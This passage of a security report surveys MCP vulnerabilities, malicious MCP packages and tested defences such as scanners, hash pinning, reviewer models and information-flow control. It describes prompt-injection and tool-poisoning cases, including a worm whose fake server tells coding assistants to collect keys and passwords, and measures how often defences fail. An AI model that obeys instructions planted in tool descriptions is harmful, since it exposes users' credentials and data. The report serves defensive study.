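| MCP Inspector (CVE-2025-49596) | Who sent the request | Version 0.14.1 |
| mcp-remote (CVE-2025-6514) | Whether a login address from the server is safe to open | Version 0.1.16 |
| Reference file server (CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2025-53110) | Whether a path really leads into a permitted folder | Version 2025.7.1 |
| Reference SQLite server (no CVE) | Whether a value can act as part of a database command | None, because Anthropic had archived the server |
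| Reference git server (CVE-2025-68143, CVE-2025-68144 and CVE-2025-68145) | Whether paths and arguments stay within what the user allowed | Releases of September and December 2025 |
| Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases (CVE-2026-14540) | Where a web request will really go | Lists of allowed and blocked addresses, added after version 1.4.0 |
| Langflow (CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186) | Who is logging in | Version 1.13.0 |

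MCP Inspector is a program for testing servers during development. Its background process starts the server under test. This process accepted requests without authentication, so an outsider could make it run commands on the developer's computer, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), the US government's entry for the flaw. The flaw's severity score was 9.4. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-49596*, Anthropic received a first report on 26 March 2025 and an independent one from Oligo Security on 18 April. The CVE entry followed in June.

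Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, had a similar weakness more than a year later. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) summarises IBM's 28 October bulletin about it. By default, Langflow logged in any visitor as an administrator, who could then use its MCP features to run code on the server. An earlier fix had made the credentials expire sooner, but Langflow still issued them to anyone who asked. The new version turns off automatic login. Nobody had publicly confirmed an attack using this weakness by early November, though criminals had used an older Langflow flaw, outside its MCP features, in ransomware campaigns.

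Attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications reach many model providers and MCP servers. On 2 September 2026, CISA added the flaw, CVE-2026-59822, to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which doesn't identify the victims or their losses. It was the first MCP flaw in the catalog, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). LiteLLM had a fallback for passing on OAuth credentials that could substitute an empty authentication object instead of refusing the request. Security engineers call this failing open, the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. The same batch of additions included flaws in other software that companies use to run AI systems, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026).

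Missing validation can also put the client at risk. The connector mcp-remote lets a host that can only start local servers use remote ones. It didn't check the login address supplied by a server before opening it, so a malicious server could use that address to run commands on the user's computer. JFrog, a software security company, disclosed the flaw in July 2025. 8kSec, which trains security testers, contrasts it with tool poisoning because the hostile text exploits ordinary code in the client and doesn't have to influence a model.

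The login stage has remained a weak point. A flaw in MCP's official Python library could let a malicious server redirect an OAuth exchange and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). The maintainers fixed it in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. A month later, The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026) reported that OpenCode, a coding assistant, could run a malicious server's code on Windows when a developer began to sign in. OpenCode's developers have patched the flaw. Under the newer authorization rules, clients have more addresses to fetch and compare, so their developers have more chances to leave out a check.

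### Flaws in the official example servers

The flaws in Anthropic's reference servers closely resemble textbook cases. The file server was supposed to stay inside certain folders, but researchers at the security company Cymulate found that it compared only the beginnings of folder names and could follow a link out of a permitted folder. The reports server in the earlier example has to avoid the same two mistakes. Trend Micro found that the SQLite server allowed SQL injection because it built queries by joining text together. It also found that developers had copied the server's repository more than 5,000 times before Anthropic archived it.

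The git server gives a model access to a software project's history. Cyata, another security company, found that the server didn't reliably stay within the repository the user had chosen and passed some arguments to the underlying git program without checking them. AI Shield Daily (2026) dates the public disclosure to 20 January 2026. By then, Anthropic had corrected the code and removed one tool.

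The Model Context Protocol project describes these servers as educational examples, not production-ready software, and Anthropic pays no bug bounties for flaws in them. But people learn from examples by copying them, and fixes to the original code don't reach those copies automatically.

### The same flaw in five organisations

Some MCP tools fetch a web address on the model's behalf. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, an outsider may be able to point the tool at a machine inside the company's network, a flaw called server-side request forgery. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang have each fixed this flaw. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, had reported all five cases. By his account,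 five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one that handles claims by military veterans.

In JPMorgan's server, one tool checked each address against a list of permitted domains, but another fetched any address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an AWS project that never fetched callers' addresses, so the vulnerability came from a feature added in the adaptation.

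In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all produce it. The five fixes fit his prediction, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because he was searching for this flaw and how many servers without it he examined is unknown. Web developers also made the same mistake long before MCP.

### A configuration changed after approval

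Cursor keeps the commands that start local MCP servers in a configuration file, which a team may share as part of a project. In July 2025, Check Point Research found that Cursor tied the user's approval to the server's name in that file and not to the command. Anyone who could edit the shared project could replace an approved command with a harmful one, and Cursor would run it without requesting new approval. Cursor fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in version 1.3, which requires approval after any change to a server's entry. Check Point demonstrated the attack but reported no victims.

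This was an ordinary programming mistake with a straightforward fix, since software can compare two versions of a command exactly. But the fix covers only what is in the file, and a remote server can rewrite its tool descriptions while its entry in the file stays the same. The NSA warns that a server the user already trusts can often gain new capabilities without any approval.

### One customer's data sent to another

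Asana, which makes project management software, opened an MCP server to its customers on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it discovered a bug that could show one organisation's data to users from another when they made a normal request. Asana took the server offline for nearly two weeks and notified about 1,000 customers. It attributed the exposure to a fault in its own code, not to an intruder, and had no evidence that anyone had misused the data.

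A flaw of this kind later turned up in MCP's official TypeScript library, where it could affect many companies at once. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) describes five advisories that the maintainers published on 20 October 2026. The most serious flaw (CVE-2026-111770) could give one client the answer meant for another. Clients number their requests from zero, so two clients normally use the same numbers. If a developer had set up one server object for all clients, the library couldn't always tell which client an answer belonged to. The official instructions for four companion packages had shown developers this setup.

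From version 2.3.0, the library no longer lets a server share the object between clients. The maintainers preferred that affected servers fail visibly rather than leak data unnoticed. After the update, an affected server stops working until its developer rewrites part of the code.

They made the fixes for two of the other flaws optional. The library never checked whether a token was meant for the server that received it (CVE-2026-111771), although MCP requires every server to do so. It also set no limit on the number of items in a tool's arguments, so one request of permitted size could exhaust the server's memory and crash it (CVE-2026-111768). Both checks now exist but are off by default, so the update gives no protection against these flaws until a developer turns them on. The update alone fixes the remaining two flaws. One let clients forward keys to another website after a redirect (CVE-2026-111769),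 and the other left an experimental feature's tasks open to other sessions (CVE-2026-111767). Servers that use only standard input and output were not affected. KIberblick mentions no attacks.

### Malicious packages

The clearest harm to users comes from servers that criminals built or altered to steal. In September 2025, Koi Security reported that a package named postmark-mcp, which let assistants send email through the Postmark service, had begun sending a hidden copy of every message to its developer. Fifteen earlier versions had been clean. Postmark was not involved with the package, and the developer deleted it after the report. Koi's estimate of about 300 affected organisations is based on download figures and a guess at how many installations were active.

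The theft took place in the server's code after the model had made a proper call. An approval dialog would have shown the user the right recipient and text, and validating the arguments wouldn't have helped either, because they were valid. Allowing the server to connect only to Postmark wouldn't have stopped the theft, because the hidden copy went out through the same service as the legitimate mail. Users could have protected themselves by staying on a version they had inspected.

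ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) summarises research on the newest case, which the security company Apiiro published on 26 November. Two servers on GitHub supposedly let Claude, Cursor or Cline check a user's reward points at cryptocurrency exchanges. Each server installed two malicious programs as soon as the host started it, before any tool call. One steals data, and the other tampers with the clipboard, where people copy the addresses of their digital wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026) reports that the malware targets Windows.

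Apiiro traced 23 wallets to the clipboard program and found that they had taken in about $49,900 since February. The operation had dozens of repositories, so some of that money may have come from people who never used an MCP server. The attack involved no prompt injection and no flaw in an assistant. Tool approval prompts offered no protection because the damage came before the first tool call.

One malware campaign did use tool poisoning to reach the model through MCP. *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер* (Antipov, 2026) describes SANDWORM_MODE, a worm in the npm package index that steals developers' keys and adds a fake MCP server to their coding assistants. The software security company Socket analysed the worm's code and found instructions in the fake server's tool definitions for the assistant to collect keys and passwords. It is unclear how often these instructions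 worked, because other parts of the worm steal the same kind of data directly and a stolen key can't be traced to the part that took it.

### The dispute over start-up commands

A host runs a command to start a local server that communicates over standard input and output. In April 2026, OX Security called this a systemic flaw at the core of MCP, claiming in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the official libraries will run any command they receive, so every developer who builds on them inherits the danger.

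The researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source program in which users can set up their own MCP server. Any system command entered there ran on the machine that hosted the program. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* reports that the command ran even if it didn't start a working MCP server, and that the error message appeared only after the command had run. The researchers first suspected a LangChain component, then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original code. Cantina examined the official Python library and also found that it takes a command with its arguments and launches the process.

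OX ran commands on six live services and reported flaws in ten products. It lists three of the products as patched, six as reported to their developers, and one as having a warning from its developers. It gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE number, so the ten entries contain only nine different numbers.

The figure of 200,000 servers is an estimate, which OX states as "up to", and is much less solid than the individual cases. OX found 7,374 exposed servers through Shodan, a search engine for systems on the internet, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. The 150 million downloads are not a count of vulnerable programs, since a program that uses the library is in danger only if someone untrustworthy can influence the command. Abderrahmane Smimite, who audited his own team's server in response to OX's report, considers the report well founded but narrower than its headline suggests,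 because it concerns untrusted start-up settings in the programs that launch servers.

Anthropic replied that running the command is an explicit part of how such servers work and that the design represents "a secure default". LangChain said that application developers must check untrusted input. FastMCP's developers, who maintain another library, pointed to the specification. Google's Gemini CLI team called the behaviour a known issue with no fix planned soon, and Cursor noted that users must accept configuration changes. CSO Online's *RCE by design* lists other projects with the same launching code, including some from AWS and NVIDIA, whose maintainers consider the behaviour intended or have declined to change it.

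Anthropic also told OX that it saw no valid vulnerability because a change to the file requires the user's explicit permission. That is a good answer for a code editor, where the person who approves the command also owns the computer, but not for a website where a visitor supplies the command and somebody else owns the machine. It also fits the editor Windsurf poorly, since OX reported that planted text could lead its model to trigger a command with no action from the user (CVE-2026-30615).

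Under the Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, the libraries don't protect a client and a local server from each other, which leaves a similar gap. In OX's website cases, however, the client and the server's owner may both be honest, and the attacker is a third person who fills in a form.

Of the three places where the missing check could go, the protocol itself is the least promising. MCP messages can be exchanged only once the server is running, so no rule about messages can stop a harmful start-up command. The specification can include rules for how hosts behave, such as the approval rule for one-click installation, but each host's developer still has to implement them.

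OX wanted the check in the official libraries, where one change would reach everybody. It proposed four measures:

- A library would run only commands from a fixed manifest, not arbitrary text.
- It would block high-risk programs by default.
- A developer who wanted to build commands from changing input would have to switch on a mode labelled as dangerous.
- Marketplaces would require a signed manifest from a developer whose identity they had verified.

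According to the blog flyingpenguin, Anthropic declined all four proposals and updated its security policy to advise caution instead. Its author sells nothing through this account, but he promotes his own secure gateway in the same post. The last proposal responds to a test in which nine of 11 registries accepted a malicious but harmless trial server that OX had submitted.

OX's best evidence against leaving the problem to applications is Flowise, a tool for building AI agents. Its developers had followed Anthropic's advice by allowing only certain commands and filtering special characters, but OX still got past the filter in one step. Upsonic, another agent framework, had the same weakness because both tools allowed `npx`, the usual launcher for MCP servers written in JavaScript, which can run other commands.

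But this also counts against one of OX's own remedies, a list of permitted programs in the official library. The list would almost have to include `npx`, because a great many legitimate servers wouldn't start without it, and it would then have the same weakness. A fixed manifest is stronger because it specifies the arguments as well as the program. However, users couldn't add an unlisted server unless they could edit the manifest, and the application would then again have to decide who may edit it.

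Only the application knows whether a command came from the computer's owner or from a stranger, so the application should make the final decision. Hardy's compiler had the same problem, because a file's name didn't show on whose authority the compiler should open it. But OX is right that a library can make the dangerous choice harder to make by accident. Its third proposal would do this with little disruption, since a desktop program with a fixed command would never need the dangerous mode. The TypeScript maintainers accepted much the same reasoning in October, when they made the library reject shared server objects even though the change broke existing servers.

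### How many cases depended on the model

The cases above total 26, counting each product or campaign once per report, the five request-forgery fixes as one case, and OX's ten products separately. LiteLLM appears twice, for different flaws.

| Role of the model | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None needed | MCP Inspector, mcp-remote, LiteLLM's authentication flaw, Langflow, the Python and TypeScript libraries, OpenCode, Cursor, Asana, postmark-mcp, the fake cryptocurrency servers, and nine of OX's ten products | 20 |
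| Often the route to a conventional flaw | The file, SQLite and git servers, and the request-forgery fixes | 4 |
| Had to obey injected text | Windsurf, and the fake server in SANDWORM_MODE | 2 |

The middle row could fit either category. A local file server normally accepts calls only from its host, so an outsider would usually have to manipulate the model to reach the flaw. But a proper check in the server would stop the harmful call regardless of what the model did.

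Five of the 26 cases involved attacks or a real exposure of customers' data: LiteLLM, Asana, postmark-mcp, the cryptocurrency servers and SANDWORM_MODE. Only in SANDWORM_MODE could a model following instructions have contributed to the harm. Judging by these cases, users have had more to fear from malicious packages and ordinary bugs than from poisoned tool descriptions.

However, the record is biased towards that conclusion. A CVE entry describes a defect in particular versions of a product, a form that suits a missing check but often doesn't suit prompt injection. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the server worked correctly and the model read what the user had asked it to read, so there was no faulty version to list. The Model Context Protocol policy covers authentication bypasses, leaked tokens and flaws in the libraries' code, and its maintainers issue CVE numbers through GitHub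 for reports within that scope. A model that follows an instruction in a tool description falls outside most of those categories. Windsurf received a CVE number for a flaw involving prompt injection, but in that case the injected text led to a command running on the user's computer, which a CVE entry can easily describe.

CISA's catalog has the same bias because it includes only flaws that have a CVE number. Prompt injections are also harder to detect afterwards. A server's log would show a valid request from the user's own account, and the sentence that prompted the request might be recorded only in the conversation, if the host had kept it.

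## Tests of defences

Some of the defences that researchers have tested act before a user accepts a server. Others act in the protocol's messages, while the assistant is working, or through the agent's design. Results are hard to compare across studies because each team chose its own attacks, but a single study can show both the protection a defence gives and the false alarms, delay or unfinished tasks it causes.

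### Scanning definitions before use

People can read a tool's definition before accepting it, or have a scanner check it. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of where MCP defences act, describes two of the best-known scanners. MCP-Scan, the Invariant Labs program used for the 5.5% estimate, inspects tool descriptions and client settings before anything runs. Cisco's MCP Scanner combines fixed rules with checks by a language model.

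*Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) trained text classifiers on malicious and harmless tool descriptions. The best classifiers separated the two groups well, but no particular feature marked a description as malicious, so they had to rely on context. This shows a weakness of fixed rules and supports David C's doubts about lists of forbidden phrases.

A scanner can have a high detection rate without distinguishing malicious tools from harmless ones. The auditing program in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) flagged 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from the MCPTox benchmark, but it looks for signs that a tool can run commands, handle files or use the network, as many harmless tools do. In another test, its code analysis detected both vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven vulnerable JavaScript servers.

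False alarms are the main drawback of scanners. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) attributes the false alarms from Cisco's product to the scanner's language model, which judges tools by their descriptions and so labels legitimate but powerful ones unsafe. The paper's own scanner, also called VIPER-MCP, analyses a server's code and then runs the server to confirm each finding. It raised no false alarms on a set of harmless servers and missed 7.7% of known flaws, while Cisco's scanner and one other each missed more than 60%. These were ordinary flaws in non-malicious code, so the result doesn't show how well any of the three would find a poisoned description.

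*MalTool* (2026) reports that two researchers read the code and descriptions of 200 real tools that a scanner had flagged and found no explicit malicious behaviour.

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports on another Cisco scanner, for agent skills, which are instruction files that an assistant loads much as it loads tool descriptions. With a small language model switched on, the scanner caught 85% of malicious skills but also flagged 40 of 60 harmless ones. If it performed equally well on MCP servers and one server in 1,000 was malicious, a higher rate than the large surveys found, it would raise roughly 780 false alarms for every malicious server it caught. A security team could use it to decide what to read first, but not to block servers automatically.

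Kraishan suggests that developers let a scanner automatically block a release over a forwarded token or a dependency without a fixed version, because his scanner was usually right about these. For command injection, where it was usually wrong, he recommends tracing how the program uses the data before asking a person to look.

### Pinning and signing

A host pins a tool definition by recording the version the user approved. It can store a hash, a short string that a standard function computes from the definition's text. Changing one character changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different text with the same hash.

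Suppose Ana connects the fact-of-the-day server from Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration to a host that pins definitions:

1. The server publishes an accurate definition. Ana approves it, and the host stores a hash of the name, description, input schema and annotations.
2. The next time it starts, the server sends the harmful description. The host computes the new hash before it gives the model anything.
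3. The two hashes differ, so the host withholds the tool and asks Ana what to do. If it also kept the old text, it can show her what changed.

If the server sends the harmful description on the first day and Ana approves it without reading it closely, the host stores the hash of the harmful text and every later comparison matches. A match shows only that the definition is the one Ana approved, not whether it is safe.

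| What the server does | Does the hash match? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a harmless description with a harmful one | No | The host catches the change |
| Publishes a harmful description from the start | Yes | The model reads it every time |
| Keeps its definition but changes its code, like postmark-mcp | Yes | The host notices nothing |
| Returns a stranger's hostile text, as in the GitHub demonstration | Yes | The host notices nothing |
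| Corrects a spelling mistake | No | Ana gets a warning about a harmless change |

To guard against changed code, Kraishan recommends that clients also pin a hash of the software package and, for a remote server, its web host. A client can't hash code that runs on someone else's computer, so a remote server's operator can still change that code unnoticed.

Pinning takes almost no computing time, but it may produce many warnings. Of the servers with several versions in the official registry, 36.4% had changed their general description, and the median gap between changed versions was one day. These are changes to registry entries, so they give only a rough idea of how often a pinned definition would change. Kraishan wants the registry to store every version of a server's tool definitions and publish the differences in machine-readable form, so that a client could show the user what changed.

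With signing, the publisher signs a definition with a secret key, and the client uses the matching public key to verify who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. A host that accepts any correctly signed version can take legitimate updates without asking the user for approval. But it will also accept a harmful update from a developer who turns malicious, because that developer has the key, whereas pinning would detect the changed text.

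### A second model as reviewer

*Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) compared signing with two other defences on MCP-style tools: a second language model that judged each proposed tool use from the request and the tool's description, and fixed rules that blocked openly risky patterns. The researchers built six tools for an imaginary office assistant and made small changes to their descriptions, such as adding a suggestion to include more information about employees. They tested GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5. The table gives their results for tool poisoning.

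| Defence | Attacks blocked | Harmless calls blocked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 6.5% | 4.83 s |
| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 8.2% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 12.9% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 18.8% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 21.6% | 6.45 s |

Signing the descriptions did little because they were harmful from the start. The second model helped most, but it blocked almost one harmless call in five, and the figure is 28.2% in another table in the paper. With all three defences, the assistant took about a third longer to respond. In a related test, the share of trials that ended in an unsafe call fell from 36% to 15%.

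Jamshidi and colleagues also report that task success fell from 93.5% to 78.4% with all three defences. But task success and the false-alarm rate add up to exactly 100% in every row of their table, so task success seems to be just the false-alarm rate subtracted from 100%, which is little evidence of how many tasks the assistant would finish.

About a quarter of the 420 publicly available tool descriptions collected for the study contained wording like that used in the attacks, such as a promise to verify something automatically. This may explain why the false alarms are so common, since a reviewer strict enough to stop subtle attacks will also stop honest developers' tools that are described this way.

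### Capability attestation and message authentication

A change to the protocol could protect the users of every host that adopts it. In *Breaking the Protocol* (January 2026), Maloyan and Namiot identified what they consider three weaknesses in MCP's design and proposed such a change. They examined the specification as it stood in December 2024, so their findings may not all apply to the July 2026 revision.

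The first claimed weakness is that servers describe their own capabilities and clients can't verify the description. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, the July revision gave servers a new way to advertise their capabilities, but clients still can't verify what servers advertise.

The second concerned sampling. A server could assign the user's role to a prompt it sent to the client's model, and none of the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) visibly distinguished such a prompt from the user's own. The July revision helps by deprecating sampling and allowing it only in reply to a client's call. But existing hosts may still support it, as the official Python library does with a warning, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*.

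The third is the lack of a boundary between servers in the model's context, which Invariant Labs exploited in Cursor. None of the changes in the July list addresses this.

Maloyan and Namiot's extension, AttestMCP, responds to all three:

- A certificate from a recognised authority states which capabilities a server may use.
- Each message carries a code that proves which server sent it and that nobody altered it, along with a time and a single-use number so that an attacker can't send it again.
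- Sampling requests name the server they came from.
- Data may pass from one server to another only with the user's permission.

The researchers ran 847 attack scenarios on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They adapted 710 of the scenarios from the older benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo. For comparison, they connected the same tools directly to the models, without MCP.

| Attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
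|---|---|---|---|
| Injection in retrieved content | 31.2% | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Influence across servers | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | Not applicable | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

The extension added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to a message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate. A model typically takes at least half a second to respond, so users wouldn't notice.

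It is less clear which part of AttestMCP produced the improvement. A certificate and an authentication code show where a message came from, but a legitimate email server would still authenticate a message containing an instruction planted by a stranger. The rule on passing data between servers seems a more likely cause, and the researchers tested it at three levels. With no restriction, 61.3% of attacks succeeded and the assistant completed 94.2% of tasks. When the user had to approve each transfer, the figures were 31.7% and 87.4%. With transfers forbidden, they were 8.7% and 61.8%.

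AttestMCP supposedly uses the middle setting, but its 8.7% figure for attacks across servers is the same as the strictest setting's. Maloyan and Namiot don't explain the match. If the result came from forbidding transfers, the defence prevented about a third of the tasks from being completed, a much larger drawback than a few milliseconds of delay.

The four attack categories don't include tool poisoning, so the study doesn't show whether AttestMCP would help against a malicious tool description. The researchers acknowledge that AttestMCP doesn't protect a user who installs a malicious server without a certificate if the host accepts uncertified servers, as it would by default during the changeover. They also assumed that users read every permission request carefully. They didn't test attempts to bypass AttestMCP, and a defence tested only on fixed attacks may look stronger than it is.

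The proposal also requires certificate authorities, run by companies such as Anthropic and Cursor, which would recognise one another's certificates and revoke a compromised one within four hours. That is a heavy commitment for an ecosystem that depends largely on volunteers. A separate proposal from May 2026, *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, would also have MCP hosts verify servers before admitting them. The July revision includes neither proposal.

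### Confirmation prompts and approval fatigue

Most hosts rely on the user to stop a harmful call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs read-only tools automatically but asks the user before running others. They warn of confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they approve them without thinking.

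On AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o3-mini needed about 48 user approvals to complete the tasks it could. Neither this study nor Maloyan and Namiot's measured how well people answer such requests, which is much harder than counting them. Both studies assumed a user who always makes the right decision, so their results for approval prompts are a best case.

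A server can also request confirmation from the user. According to the Model Context Protocol release post, the database company Supabase plans to do this before its tools create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data. The server has information about what the query will do, so its request can be more specific than the host's. This protects users from a model's mistakes, but not from a malicious server.

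### Sandboxes, network limits and checks on each call

A sandbox that blocked access to the clipboard and the user's files would have contained much of the damage from the fake cryptocurrency servers. It would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, which worked through a tool's description. Users also can't sandbox a remote server, so they can only limit what the host sends to it.

Outbound network limits let a program connect only to listed addresses. They can stop a server from sending a stolen key to an attacker's machine, but they don't help when the data leaves through a permitted service, as it did when Claude published private information on GitHub. Tools that search or browse the web need access to almost any address, so a short list would make them useless.

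Another option is to check each call against a list of what the user has authorised. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a user who is allowed to read a calendar note. A planted instruction directs the assistant to send a secret to an outsider, and the user absent-mindedly clicks "approve". The call still fails because no rule authorises sending anything to that address, and under this design approval can't create a new permission.

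Liu built two systems of this kind, one central and one split between a gateway and a server. Both blocked all 18 scripted violations and completed all 25 legitimate workflows. Liu designed the violations around the rules the systems enforce, so this result mainly shows that the checks work as intended. A more informative test ran 24 AgentDojo tasks with a live DeepSeek model. Attackers reached four goals when the model was unprotected, and both systems blocked every call the attackers wanted. The central system added about 0.3 milliseconds to copying a file.

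The difficult part is setting the permissions. If they are too narrow, the system refuses legitimate calls that differ slightly from what its author expected. If they are broad enough to be useful, some leaks remain possible. For example, when an assistant may both read the payroll file and email Ana's manager, a check on each call can confirm that the recipient is permitted, but it has no record that the text being sent came from the payroll file. Limits on a whole session stopped such leaks in Liu's tests, but they also blocked unrelated work.

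### The three-capability rule

Willison proposed a rule that applies to the session as a whole. Under this rule, an assistant becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta". The assistant in Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration had all three.

Suppose Ana's assistant can open payroll files, read email from strangers and send email. Removing any one of these abilities prevents that kind of theft:

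- Without payroll access or other private data, the attacker has nothing to steal.
- Without email from strangers or other outside text, the attacker has no way to plant an instruction.
- Without a way to send anything out, the data stays inside.

A host can apply the rule when the user connects servers, by refusing a combination that includes all three abilities. It can also allow the combination and track what the assistant reads. Once the assistant has read both a stranger's email and a private file, the host blocks outgoing messages or asks for approval each time. The second approach lets the assistant do more work, and it requires fewer approvals than asking about every message.

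The Model Context Protocol post of March 2026 applies the rule to whole sessions, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a single server rarely has all three abilities. A host needs to know which abilities each tool has to apply the rule automatically, but the four existing annotations don't describe them well enough.

The rule is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the model resisting planted instructions. But an ordinary email account breaks it, because the inbox contains both private messages and text from strangers, and the account can send mail. Following the rule strictly would rule out many of the assistants people want. The rule also addresses only theft. A planted instruction to delete a user's files can still work, because deleting files doesn't require communicating with the outside.

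### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Some agent designs go further and prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. They build on another of Willison's ideas, the Dual LLM pattern, in which one model plans and can call tools but doesn't read untrusted text, and a second model reads that text but has no tools.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used this pattern in FIDES, an agent developed at Microsoft. If Ana asked it to summarise an email from outside the company and send the summary to her manager, it would work as follows:

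1. The planning model requests the email. FIDES labels the text untrusted and stores it in a variable, so the planning model sees only the variable's name.
2. The planning model asks the second model to summarise the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another variable, which is also untrusted.
3. The planning model sends the second variable to Ana's manager. FIDES allows this because no untrusted text influenced the choice of tool or recipient.

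An instruction hidden in the email could spoil the summary, but it couldn't make the agent open the payroll file, because the model that reads the instruction can't call tools.

The labels follow simple rules, known as information-flow control. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. A second label lists who may read the data, and combined data keeps only the readers that its sources share. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both:

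{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Before each tool call, ordinary software checks the labels against a policy. A typical policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if it was based solely on trusted data. Another allows a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from the text before it can continue. FIDES can limit that information to a fixed form, such as a yes-or-no answer to whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer carries one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction. The planning model may also read the full text, but its whole context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions.

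CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is stricter. Its planning model writes the steps as a program based only on the user's request, so nothing the tools return can change the plan. Each piece of data also carries restrictions on where the program may send it.

Unlike scanners and trained models, these designs can guarantee that every call that runs satisfies the policy, provided the labels and policies are correct. Costa and colleagues prove that their system, FIDES, can prevent data from flowing directly to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The proof doesn't cover what an observer could infer from the order or timing of the agent's calls. In their AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. With the policy checks off, 21 attacks succeeded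 against FIDES, so hiding the text didn't stop every attack by itself.

### The cost in completed tasks

The guarantee is expensive. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
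| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion across the four types fell from about 84% to 50%. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. That comparison is a fair measure of their design, but it doesn't show what a user would give up. A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for CaMeL and similar designs at up to 30% on the same benchmark.

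Some of the loss is unavoidable, because many of the banking tasks require the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which these designs are meant to prevent. The software can't detect that the user would have approved of those instructions.

Larger systems have the same problem, because labels become steadily more restrictive as agents combine data and pass it on. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes simulations in which every arrangement of agents the researchers tried led to some loss. Using more agents and giving sensitive tools to only a few of them reduced the loss. The researchers conclude that systems will also need safe ways to relax labels.

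Kolluri and colleagues, who also work mainly at Microsoft, object to the usual comparison because an ordinary agent completes more tasks than agents like FIDES only if somebody approves all its consequential actions. The figures for agents like FIDES assume that nobody is available to approve anything. When only tasks completed without approvals are counted, the ranking reverses. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia, the researchers' improved version of FIDES.

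Prudentia gives its planning model the policies, so the model can look for a plan that satisfies them. It can also ask the user to approve a piece of text as trustworthy. If Ana's colleague emails her a list of ten jobs, she can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. With o4-mini and approvals allowed, Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with about 19 approvals in total, compared with 75.7% and 37 for FIDES. The lower number of approvals is a good reason to use Prudentia at companies whose staff already approve every action. It matters less to someone who has turned approvals off, because they would notice only that the assistant stops more often.

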